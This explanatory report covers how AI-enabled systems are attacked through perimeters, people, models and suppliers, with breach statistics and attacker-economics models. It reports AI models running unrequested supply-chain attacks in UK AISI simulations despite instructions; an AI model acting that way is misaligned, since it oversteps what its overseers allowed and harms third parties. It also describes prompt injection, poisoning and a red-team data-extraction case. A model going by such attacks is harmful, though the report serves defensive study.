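# Attacks on AI-enabled systems through people, models and suppliers

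## What is an AI-enabled system, and by which routes can it be attacked?

An AI-enabled system is a product, or an organisation's internal system, in which a trained model reads inputs, gives advice or takes actions. Developers usually give the model instructions (prompts), documents to look up, a memory of earlier exchanges and tools to operate. The model and these additions make up the AI component. If the tools let it act, for instance by sending email or running code, the AI component is an agent. The rest of the system is ordinary computing, such as web servers, databases, staff accounts and a lot of third-party software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) therefore treats the model as one component of a larger system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues)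 points out that researchers tend to study models in isolation, although in practice the models sit inside larger pipelines.

An attacker can get into an AI-enabled system by four routes. The first is the perimeter, the internet-facing software and devices that separate an organisation's systems from outsiders. The second is people, whom an attacker can deceive or recruit. The third is the AI component, because whoever controls what a model reads can influence what it does. The fourth is the supply chain, the outside parties whose code, models, data or services the system depends on. Many security practitioners believe that capable attackers avoid whichever route an organisation defends best. If they are right, a company that spends most of its security budget on the perimeter may do little to stop a capable attacker, who can use one of the other three routes.

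### An example company

Suppose a company sells invoicing software to small businesses. Customers write in by email, and an AI support assistant drafts the replies. The assistant runs on a hosted language model, which means the company sends text over the internet to a model on an outside provider's machines. The assistant can search internal documents such as manuals, old support tickets and the refund policy. When a customer reports a bug, the assistant can also open a code change, a proposed edit to the product's source code. A support employee approves each refund, and an engineer approves each release.

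Suppose a customer complains that an invoice shows the wrong tax. The assistant combines the email with its standing instructions and the few internal documents its search finds, and sends them to the provider. The provider returns a draft reply, a suggested refund and perhaps a proposed fix. The support employee reads the draft and clicks "approve". The engineer looks over the fix, and an automated process then tests, assembles and publishes the new version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a reference diagram of how businesses adopt language models. It shows a similar arrangement, with a model connected to outside applications and data sources through a library of linking code.

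| What the company depends on | What an attacker could gain there | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Website, mail server, remote-access gateway | A foothold on the company's own machines | Perimeter |
| Support staff and engineers | An approved refund or release, or a working login | People |
| Internal IT help desk | A password reset on someone else's account | People |
| The assistant, with its prompts, documents and tools | Whatever the assistant may read or do | AI component |
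| Model provider | Customer email, or control over the model's answers | Supply chain |
| Open-source packages | Code that runs inside the product | Supply chain |
| Build pipeline on a rented service | Control over what customers install | Supply chain |
| Data vendors | Influence over the documents that the assistant finds | Supply chain |

A real company's list would be longer. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, including the labelling of training data, the hardware and the channels that deliver updates.

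### Getting in, and making it hard to get in

Initial access is an intruder's first entry into a system, and breach reports count intrusions by how the intruder gained it. The later steps (moving between machines, gaining higher permissions, copying data out) can look much the same however the intruder got in.

An attacker often needs only a credential to get in, without exploiting any software flaw. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. After an employee logs in, her browser keeps a token so that she does not have to log in again for every page. Programs identify themselves to one another with similar strings, usually called API keys. The example company's assistant holds one for the model provider and others for the document store and the code repository. Multi-factor authentication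 requires further proof in addition to the password, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. It stops a thief who has only the password, but does much less against someone who copies the token after login, because the check has already taken place.

A package registry is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which developers install code that others have published. A build pipeline is the automated process that tests, builds and publishes software. Pipelines are attractive targets because they hold the credentials for publishing. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations in the pipeline of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, that could have allowed an attacker to create malicious releases of the framework.

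Security staff call a system hardened when they have patched its known flaws, left few services reachable from the internet, and put strong authentication on those that remain. At the example company, this would mean installing the gateway vendor's fixes within days, shutting down the forgotten test server, moving the administration page to the internal network, and giving each employee a hardware key. An attacker scanning the company from outside would then find little to exploit except a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. The company could still be attacked by other routes, such as the customer email that the assistant reads every morning, the packages that the pipeline downloads at night, or a help desk that may reset a password for anyone who sounds convincing on the telephone.

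### One intrusion can belong to two routes

An attacker might send a link to a fake login page to the maintainer of a small open-source package that the example company uses. The maintainer can publish new versions of the package, so if she types in her password, the attacker can use it to publish a version that contains malicious code. The company's build pipeline might then fetch that version the same night. This is an attack through people, because the maintainer was tricked, and also a supply-chain intrusion at the company, whose staff never had any contact with the attacker. People who compile breach reports have to choose between the two if they record only one cause per incident. If they record several, the percentages for each cause will add up to more than 100%.

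Attacks that use stolen credentials are the hardest to assign to a route. An intruder who logs in through the remote-access gateway with an employee's password gets past a perimeter device without exploiting any flaw in it. The password may have come from a telephone call, from malware on a home computer or from a breach at another firm. If investigators record only that the intruder used a valid account, the route cannot be identified from their record.

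Attacks on the AI component are even harder to classify. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an electricity-grid operator uses an AI assistant. An adversary tampers with a document source or a model update upstream, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. An analyst who sorts by type of attack could classify parts of this event as prompt injection (text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one), data poisoning, supply-chain compromise, model misuse or operator deception. In a smaller case at the example company, a doctored document from a data vendor leads the assistant to recommend a refund, and an employee approves it. This attack involves the supplier, the AI component and a person, and a control on any of the three might have stopped the payment.

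### How NIST and MITRE sort attacks on AI

Two public classifications have become common reference points. The narrower is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system (predictive models, which classify or forecast, or generative ones, which produce text and images), by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt a service (availability), to make it misperform (integrity) or to extract protected information (privacy). Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

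A hidden instruction in a customer's email to the example company shows how the sorting works. The system is generative, and the attack happens after deployment. The sender might be attacking integrity, to get a refund, or privacy, to get other customers' data. The attack relies on a capability that Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to alter material that the model takes in while running. The sender needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so this is a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Poisoning, which alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, happens earlier and needs a different capability.

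Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on, which they assign to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their scheme therefore does not cover the theft of an engineer's password and then of the customer database, even if the database feeds the assistant. They acknowledge that AI, being software, inherits many weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, but they classify only the supply-chain attacks that depend on the statistical behaviour of models, such as hiding a trigger in a pre-trained model.

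MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers more of ordinary security. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of how intruders behave, and intends the two to complement each other. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are aims an attacker pursues during an operation, with specific techniques under them. Fourteen cross-reference a tactic in ATT&CK, including initial access, credential access and exfiltration. The two without a counterpart are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. Attacks on AI-enabled systems therefore largely resemble other intrusions in their aims. ATLAS also has an entry for the use of valid accounts, which lists API keys alongside usernames and passwords. Its supply-chain entry, however, covers only the parts specific to AI, and the example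 company's forgotten test server falls under ATT&CK.

MITRE also grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Tampering with AI hardware in transit to the customer is Feasible, overwriting a victim's stored software images with doctored ones is Demonstrated, and compromising AI software packages is Realized. The grades help defenders distinguish research concerns from attacks that have happened, but they do not measure frequency, and a Realized technique can still be very rare. The number of entries does not measure danger either, because it reflects cataloguers' work as well as attackers' activity. MITRE (2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

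### Why an ordinary intrusion is often easier than a mathematical attack

Much of the research on attacking models rests on gradients. The gradient of a model's error with respect to its input measures how much each small change in the input would raise that error. In the Fast Gradient Sign Method, one of the techniques that Smith and Ingram review, the attacker starts from a clean input *x* whose correct label is *y* and computes

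$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* for the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and *ε* for a step too small for a person to notice. The attack changes each pixel of an image slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, which can make the model label a school bus as an ostrich.

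The formula requires *θ*, which the example company's model provider does not disclose. The formula also works better on images, whose values vary continuously, than on text, where an attacker has to replace whole words or fragments of words. The altered input must also still work after passing through any filters and conversions between the attacker and the model. An attacker who wants the customer database can avoid these difficulties by using one working login.

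Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems driven by machine learning, and that security practitioners had therefore given low priority to defences against mathematical attacks. One of their analyses examined web pages that had evaded a phishing detector, and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, most of them from ATLAS, and found recurring weaknesses in them. Sometimes the attack would not have served a realistic attacker's purpose, sometimes existing techniques outside machine learning would have largely contained it, and sometimes academics had carried it out with no malicious party involved.

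Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. Its paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote every prompt by hand. Because a red team chooses its own methods, these results show that basic techniques can be enough to break a product, but not which techniques criminals prefer.

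*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and have no ready way to query it, and the paper cites Apruzzese as saying that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade one. Smith and Ingram, as well as Bullwinkel and colleagues, also rely on Apruzzese and colleagues, so the agreement in this literature is less independent than it looks. A victim would also struggle to tell from a successful evasion whether the attacker had used gradients.

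Attackers can also partly get around their lack of access to a model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that attack strings optimised on a model with published parameters can also work on closed models, which attackers can only query. MITRE lists the use of such stand-in models as Demonstrated, one grade below Realized. The case against mathematical attacks on language models therefore rests mostly on how much effort they take and whether attackers need them, and less on whether they can work.

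Smith and Ingram say that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access", but a hardened perimeter denies that access. Their comparison also leaves out the Microsoft team's hand-written prompts, which attack the AI component without gradients or a stolen password. An outsider who has no login at the example company and knows nothing about its model can still email the assistant.

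## Why would a capable attacker go round a strong defence?

Capable attackers are thought to avoid a strong perimeter because an attacker needs only one way into a system, while a defender has to guard all of them. Ross Anderson describes this imbalance in *Security Economics*, and some textbooks turn it into a rule. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites one whose Principle of Easiest Penetration is that defenders must assume an intruder will try every available method. Practitioners more often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link.

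"Weakest" could mean the route most likely to succeed or the one that takes the fewest resources, and these may be different routes. A simple model of how an attacker chooses between routes makes the argument precise enough to test.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose an attacker wants the customer database of the invoicing company in the earlier example. The database is worth *V* to the attacker. An attempt by a given route succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* whether or not it succeeds, so the expected profit from that route is

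$$pV - c$$

The attacker takes the route with the highest expected profit, or leaves the company alone if every route would lose money. The table gives illustrative numbers for three routes, with *V* set at 1,000. The last two columns show the expected profit after the company halves *p* at the help desk, and then after *p* also halves at the supplier.

| Route | *p* at first | *c* | Profit at first | Help desk hardened | Supplier hardened too |
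|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter exploit | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Help-desk deception | 0.2 | 20 | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| Supplier compromise | 0.3 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

At first the attacker calls the help desk, which is the least likely of the three routes to work but costs so little that it is the most profitable. If the company spends heavily on its perimeter and cuts the chance of a successful exploit from 0.5 to 0.1, the attacker's profit from that route falls from 100 to a loss of 300, but the attacker still calls the help desk. The company still needs its perimeter defences, because the exploit costs 400 only as a result of earlier spending. If the company stopped patching and the cost fell to 50, an exploit with the original 0.5 chance of success would earn 450 and become the best route.

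Hardening the help desk moves the attacker to the supplier, and hardening the supplier as well moves the attacker to the perimeter. Each new route costs the attacker more, and the attacker's profit falls from 180 to 150 and then to 100. But the chance that the attack succeeds rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5. The company becomes a less attractive target, but if a breach costs it 1,000, its expected loss per attempt rises from 200 to 500.

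Whether the hardening was worthwhile depends on what else the attacker could do. If attacking another company would yield a profit of 120, the attacker leaves once the best route here yields only 100, and the invoicing company loses nothing. If the attacker wants only this database, the two improvements have done harm, at least until the company also strengthens its perimeter. The argument for going round a strong defence therefore assumes that attackers can find and exploit the weak route, and that they move to another route when the company closes the one they prefer.

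### Why many weak links go unattacked

If attackers reliably found everyone's weakest link, most people who use the internet would be victims again and again. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set out to explain why they are not. They cite a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year. Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks strangers for money does not study one person at a time. The criminal tries one method on a large number of people, *N*, and makes a profit only if the whole campaign does. In slightly simplified notation, the profit is

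$$U = (1 - s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that person *i* falls for the method, *G<sub>i</sub>* is what the criminal gains if so, *s* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and *C(N)* is the cost of reaching everyone. The criminal is up against the combined effort of the whole crowd. A careless person can escape because too few others are careless in the same way.

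Their example is a bank customer who uses her dog's name as a password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The method then opens one account in a million. Because it is simple, perhaps a hundred criminals try it, and they all reach the same account and split the money. If the account holds $100, the attack is worth an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent to each criminal per person attacked.

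Methods that require work on each victim have a different problem, which is choosing the victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with spam. Deceiving a help desk by telephone is not scalable when the caller has to research the company and the employee he is impersonating. He has to choose targets well, but nobody can see from outside which ones will be profitable. If a fraction *d* of targets would be profitable, and the criminal needs a fraction *T* of attempts to succeed, then the outward signs he relies on must be about *T/d* times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. With one profitable target in 10,000 and a need to succeed once in 20 attempts, the signs must be about 500 times as common. For comparison, mammograms are positive about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it, according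 to figures Herley gives.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, concludes that an attacker who works on individual targets needs value to be visible from outside and concentrated in a few targets. Most consumers do not meet those conditions, but a company can. The invoicing company's website names its staff and customers, and a single database holds all the customers' records. Florêncio and Herley say that their model covers strangers who attack consumers for money, and leaves out persistent attackers who have picked a particular victim. Their work is therefore good evidence against the weakest-link argument as a general law of the internet, but much weaker evidence about a company that somebody has already decided to attack.

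Florêncio and Herley give an example of why a criminal might go round a strong defence. Other researchers had shown that a thief could trick a shop's payment terminal into accepting a chip-and-PIN card without the right PIN. Florêncio and Herley thought criminals did not need this attack, since European shops also accepted American cards that lacked the protection. They were reasoning from incentives and did not measure what card thieves did.

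The attacker's prize matters as well as the routes to it. Herley argues that bank passwords are easy to steal but hard to turn into money, because banks can reverse most transfers and thieves need accomplices to pass the money on. So *V* is what the attacker can get out of the data, which may be far less than the company would lose. *Weakest link fallacy* similarly argues that a system can be designed to survive the failure of its weakest part. For example, if card readers refuse numbers on a regularly updated blacklist, a fraudster can abuse a card for only a short time. In the invoicing example, reducing *V* from 1,000 to 400 would leave the original help-desk call with a profit of 60 and make both other routes loss-making, which hardening any single route could not do.

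### Do blocked offenders move elsewhere?

Criminologists have long studied the second assumption because critics of locks, cameras and patrols object that these measures only move crime elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, occurs when protecting one target also reduces crime against others nearby.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They concluded that displacement is the exception, and that when it does occur, it is on average smaller than the project's reduction in crime. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluations included 572 checks for displacement or diffusion, with displacement found in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

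| Kind of displacement | Checks | Share that found it |
|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% |
| To another type of crime | 140 | 26% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% |

An attacker who tries another route into an AI-enabled system is changing method, and one who moves to another company is changing target. On these figures, offenders changed target somewhat more often than they changed method. But only 11 of the 49 checks found a change of method, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

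Older reviews reached similar conclusions. Eck's 1993 review found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies, and Hesseling's 1994 review found none in 40% of 55 studies. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues called displacement "far from inevitable". Bowers and Guerette worked on both of the more recent reviews, so the findings of those two are not quite independent.

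Two of the Center's cases involve financial crime. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign that the fraudsters had moved to a range of other crimes. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced robberies there, and robbery of banks or other targets did not appear to rise in response. The Center's explanation is that offenders know only some methods and places, and need time to learn new ones. A person who can talk a help desk into resetting a password may not know how to compromise a software supplier.

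There is reason to expect more movement among people who attack computers, because they do not have to travel and can often buy the skill or the stolen login they lack. They are also harder to observe. The Center warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up something difficult to detect, such as internet fraud. Email phishing has fallen and voice phishing (deceiving someone by telephone into giving access or information) has risen, which may be because attackers changed method. Most of the research, however, concerns street crime and local policing. It supports the expectation that a hardened help desk will put some attackers off altogether, but a company cannot use it to estimate how many.

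### Opportunists and persistent attackers

The average across all offenders hides a large difference between types. According to the Center, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for new targets or learn new skills, while casual offenders tend to give up. The same distinction applies to attackers on companies, and it has a large effect on the model's results.

An opportunist usually knows one or two methods and compares the invoicing company with thousands of others. He moves on when the best route he can use would earn him less than attacking another company. Every improvement to the defences on his preferred route helps against him, even if other routes stay open, because he may lack the skill or patience to use them.

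A persistent, well-funded attacker wants something only this company has. A foreign intelligence service, for instance, might want the invoices of one defence contractor among the company's customers. If the prize is worth 10,000 to the service, then with the original probabilities and costs the expected payoff is 1,980 through the help desk, 2,850 through the supplier and 4,600 through the perimeter. The perimeter is now the best route despite its higher cost, because the chance of success matters much more than the cost when the prize is this large. In this example, the perimeter becomes the best choice once *V*, the value of the prize, passes about 1,270. A defence that only makes attacks more expensive will therefore deter poorer attackers but won't divert the richest ones. To send a rich attacker to another route, the company has to make an attack on the current route less likely to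 succeed.

That result assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying until one succeeds needs 1/*p* attempts on average, at an average total cost of *c/p*. That is 100 for the help desk (five calls at 20 each), 500 for the supplier and 800 for the perimeter, so the help desk is again the best route, whatever the size of the prize. Halving the chance of success per call raises the help desk's total only to 200, so the attacker would still choose it. The company would have to cut that chance below 0.04 to make the supplier cheaper. Florêncio and Herley similarly define the weakest link, for an attacker with one victim in mind, as the attack with the highest ratio of success probability to cost.

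In practice, no attacker gets unlimited independent attempts. A help desk that has refused one suspicious caller may warn its staff about the next, and a failed exploit may alert the people who watch the network. Much of the value of detection comes from limiting even a patient attacker to a few tries. A company loses that benefit if it treats each failed call as an isolated nuisance.

### If exploits become cheap

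The 400 that a perimeter exploit costs in the example pays mostly for skilled labour, which is needed to find a flaw in the gateway, write code that exploits it and make the code reliable. If an AI model could do most of that work and the cost fell to 100, the perimeter would earn the attacker 400, more than twice as much as the help desk. Even if the other routes cost nothing, help-desk calls would earn only 200 and an attack on the supplier 300. Cheaper labour would therefore help perimeter attacks most, and the strongest argument for going round the perimeter could weaken quickly.

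The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked this ability through 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months by the institute's November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. Two models that AISI tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks and completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

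That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had strong controls on logins and administration, automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted weakness. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50.

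These very low prices do not include the cost of getting through a perimeter. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the test began from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to notice the intrusion and respond. The test mainly measured the work that follows initial access. Cheaper work at that stage makes every way in more attractive, including the help desk, where a successful caller may get only a junior employee's login and still have to reach the database from there.

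Tests on real products come closer to the perimeter question. The security company Irregular set models to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the hardest grade. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model built a complete attack on a web browser and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. These are serious results, although the browser attack needed someone to open a file and the other began from an ordinary user's account. A fall in cost from 400 to 100 is still a supposition for a well-maintained gateway, but it looks more plausible than it would have a year earlier.

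Who benefits depends partly on access. Developers put safeguards on the models they host, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements. If that gap holds, models as capable as the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra would be available for download in the first half of 2027. An AI agent can also be the attacker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol carried through a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 6.3% of its runs, while a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%.

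The change in costs may affect small companies more than large ones. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If an exploit costs $100,000 and each victim yields $50, the attacker needs 2,000 victims to break even. If it costs $1,000, the attacker needs only 20. Software with few users, such as the invoicing company's product, has had some protection because attackers could not recover the cost of attacking it.

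Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, and British government departments have begun to do so. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how teams received access to frontier models and built their own tools around them, including one that ran public code through a series of checks designed to challenge the tool's own findings. Publishing code lets attackers study it too, but this code had passed a review before publication, so departments could share it with model providers with little further delay. Defenders of private code can search it before any outsider sees it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

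In the example, with exploits at 100, defenders would have to bring the perimeter's *p* down from 0.5 to below 0.28 before the help desk became the attacker's best choice again. Finding flaws will lower *p* that far only if the fixes reach the machines in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor. The invoicing company could meet that standard for code its own engineers write, but it has to wait for the vendor to patch its remote-access gateway, and an attacker with a capable model can act before the patch arrives.

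## How often do intrusions begin with people, suppliers or software flaws?

In 2025, attackers got into organisations by exploiting software flaws more often than by any other single method. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts exploits at 31% of breaches, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* puts them at 32% of investigations. These figures cover only successful intrusions, and many organisations leave known flaws unfixed for weeks, so plenty of attackers never met a strong perimeter. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem against the belief that capable attackers avoid the perimeter.

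### The two datasets

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurers. It adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases, and its analysts describe every case in the same terms. The 2026 edition of its breach report covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches. A breach here means an unauthorised party definitely obtained data, so an attack that only knocks a website offline does not count.

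Mandiant is a Google-owned firm that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. Its figures come from its own cases in 2025, which took more than 500,000 hours of work. It gives separate figures for cloud cases, in which the intruder reached computing services that the victim rents from a provider.

| | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Jan to Dec 2025 | Jan to Dec 2025 |
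| Basis for the first-step figures | About 20,000 breaches | Cases with a known entry point | Cloud cases |
| **First step** | | | |
| Exploited software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing by email | 16% (includes text messages) | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing | 6% (includes other live deception) | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Insider | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | Not given | 5% | 17% |
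| Prior compromise | Not given | 10% | Not given |
| Web compromise | Not given | 8% | Not given |
| Other | Not given | 13% | 9% |
| **Involved at any stage** | | | |
| Human element | 62% | Not given | Not given |
| Third party | 48% | Not given | Not given |
| Credential abuse | 39% | Not given | Not given |

The "prior compromise" category covers cases where one group breaks in and then sells or hands its access to another. Mandiant records the handover as the entry point, so the original route is missing from a tenth of its cases. Its ransomware cases hint at the original route. Handovers were the most common entry point in those cases, at 30%, and the first group had most often got in through a web compromise, a category that covers malicious adverts and doctored websites.

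Which route ranks first depends partly on how finely a report divides its categories. Mandiant counts exploits as one category but splits attacks through people into several. Voice phishing, email phishing, insiders and web compromises together account for 31% of all its cases, almost as many as exploits. That total slightly overstates the role of people, because some compromised websites infect a visitor's machine without tricking anyone. In Verizon's figures, phishing and live deception together account for 22%, well below exploits, but Verizon leaves out breaches that insiders caused by mistake or by misusing their access.

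### Why the percentages overlap

Mandiant assigns each case to one entry point, so its figures for how intrusions began add up to 100%. Verizon also reports how breaches began, but its figures of 62% for the human element and 48% for third parties count involvement at any stage. The same breach can therefore be counted in both, and also among those that began with an exploit.

Suppose an attacker exploits a published flaw in the invoicing company's remote-access gateway and reads staff email. Posing as a colleague, the attacker then writes to a support employee, obtains a password for the customer database, and uses it. Mandiant would record this breach once, as an exploit. Verizon would also record that it began with an exploit, but would count it as involving a third party, because another company makes the gateway, and a human element, because the attacker tricked an employee. The breach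 would also be among the 39% that involve credential abuse at some point, because the attacker used the password.

The third-party figure needs the most care. Verizon combines three kinds of breach in it:

- The attacker gets in through a vendor's software, either because the product has a flaw or because someone has planted malicious code in it.
- The vendor holds the organisation's data, and the attacker takes it from the vendor's systems.
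- The vendor has a connection to the organisation's systems, or credentials for them, and the attacker uses the vendor to get in.

Verizon counts a breach through a flaw in a vendor's product as a third-party breach, and notes that most of the exploited flaws in its report are of this kind. The 48% of breaches that involved a third party is therefore a poor measure of the supply-chain route, because an unpatched gateway is a perimeter weakness whoever made it. If between half and all of the exploit breaches count as third-party breaches, they make up roughly 16 to 31 of the 48 percentage points, leaving roughly 17% to 32% of breaches in which a third party was involved in some other way. This estimate is crude, because the percentages for exploit and third-party breaches have slightly different bases and an exploit breach can also involve a compromised vendor.

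Even this remainder includes cases where the vendor did nothing wrong. If a thief steals an employee's password for a rented data service and uses it to copy the company's files, Verizon counts the breach as involving a third party because the vendor held the files. An investigator could equally classify it as a stolen credential. That may explain part of the gap between Verizon's 48% and Mandiant's 5%. Mandiant uses "third-party compromise" only when an attacker breaks into one organisation and uses that access to reach others, and it lists malicious changes to software under "other".

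Both reports cover one large campaign, in which attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft. Its Drift application connects to the customer records that companies keep with Salesforce, and the attackers used the tokens to take those companies' data. Verizon classifies this as two kinds of third-party breach, because the attackers got in through one vendor and took the data from another. Mandiant adds that the group downloaded source code from the victims and searched it for more credentials.

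The third-party share of breaches has also grown quickly. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reported that it doubled from 15% to 30%, and in the next edition it rose another 18 points to 48%. Exploits rose 11 points in the same year as that latest increase, from 20% to 31%. If nearly all of those exploits used flaws in vendors' products, they could account for more than half of the latest rise in third-party breaches. Part of the 48% may therefore reflect companies' own patching problems rather than dishonest or careless suppliers.

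The human-element figure of 62% is similarly broad. Verizon describes it as the unintentional human contribution to breaches. Attacks that deceive or pressure people appear in 21% of breaches and miscellaneous errors in 8%, so even with no overlap, the two account for less than half of the 62%. Much of the rest probably comes from stolen or reused passwords. Training staff to recognise a suspicious caller would not prevent those breaches, so the 62% overstates what such training could achieve.

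### What breach reports miss

A breach report does not show how often attackers try each route, or how often they succeed. Suppose attackers make *a<sub>i</sub>* attempts by route *i* and succeed with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that someone discovers a successful intrusion, traces it back to its first step and passes the case to the people who compile the report. The share of the report that goes to route *i* is then

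$$\text{share}_i = \frac{a_i s_i t_i}{\sum_j a_j s_j t_j}$$

Suppose attackers try the perimeters of 10,000 companies and succeed 1% of the time, and call 500 help desks and succeed 20% of the time. Each route produces 100 breaches. If investigators trace 60 of the perimeter breaches but only 30 of the telephone ones, the perimeter will account for 67% of the traced breaches in their report. A reader might conclude that perimeter breaches are twice as common, although the numbers are equal. The report also wouldn't show that each call was 20 times as likely to succeed as each exploit attempt.

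The real values of *t* are unknown, but evidence suggests they vary a lot between attackers. Extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies benefit from staying hidden, and the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before detection, compared with nine days for ransomware. Some espionage intrusions will never be discovered. Breach reports therefore cover spies least completely, although the claim about going round strong defences is supposed to apply best to them. Spies are also a minority in the recorded cases, with state-affiliated groups behind close to 15% of the breaches for which Verizon could identify the type of outside attacker.

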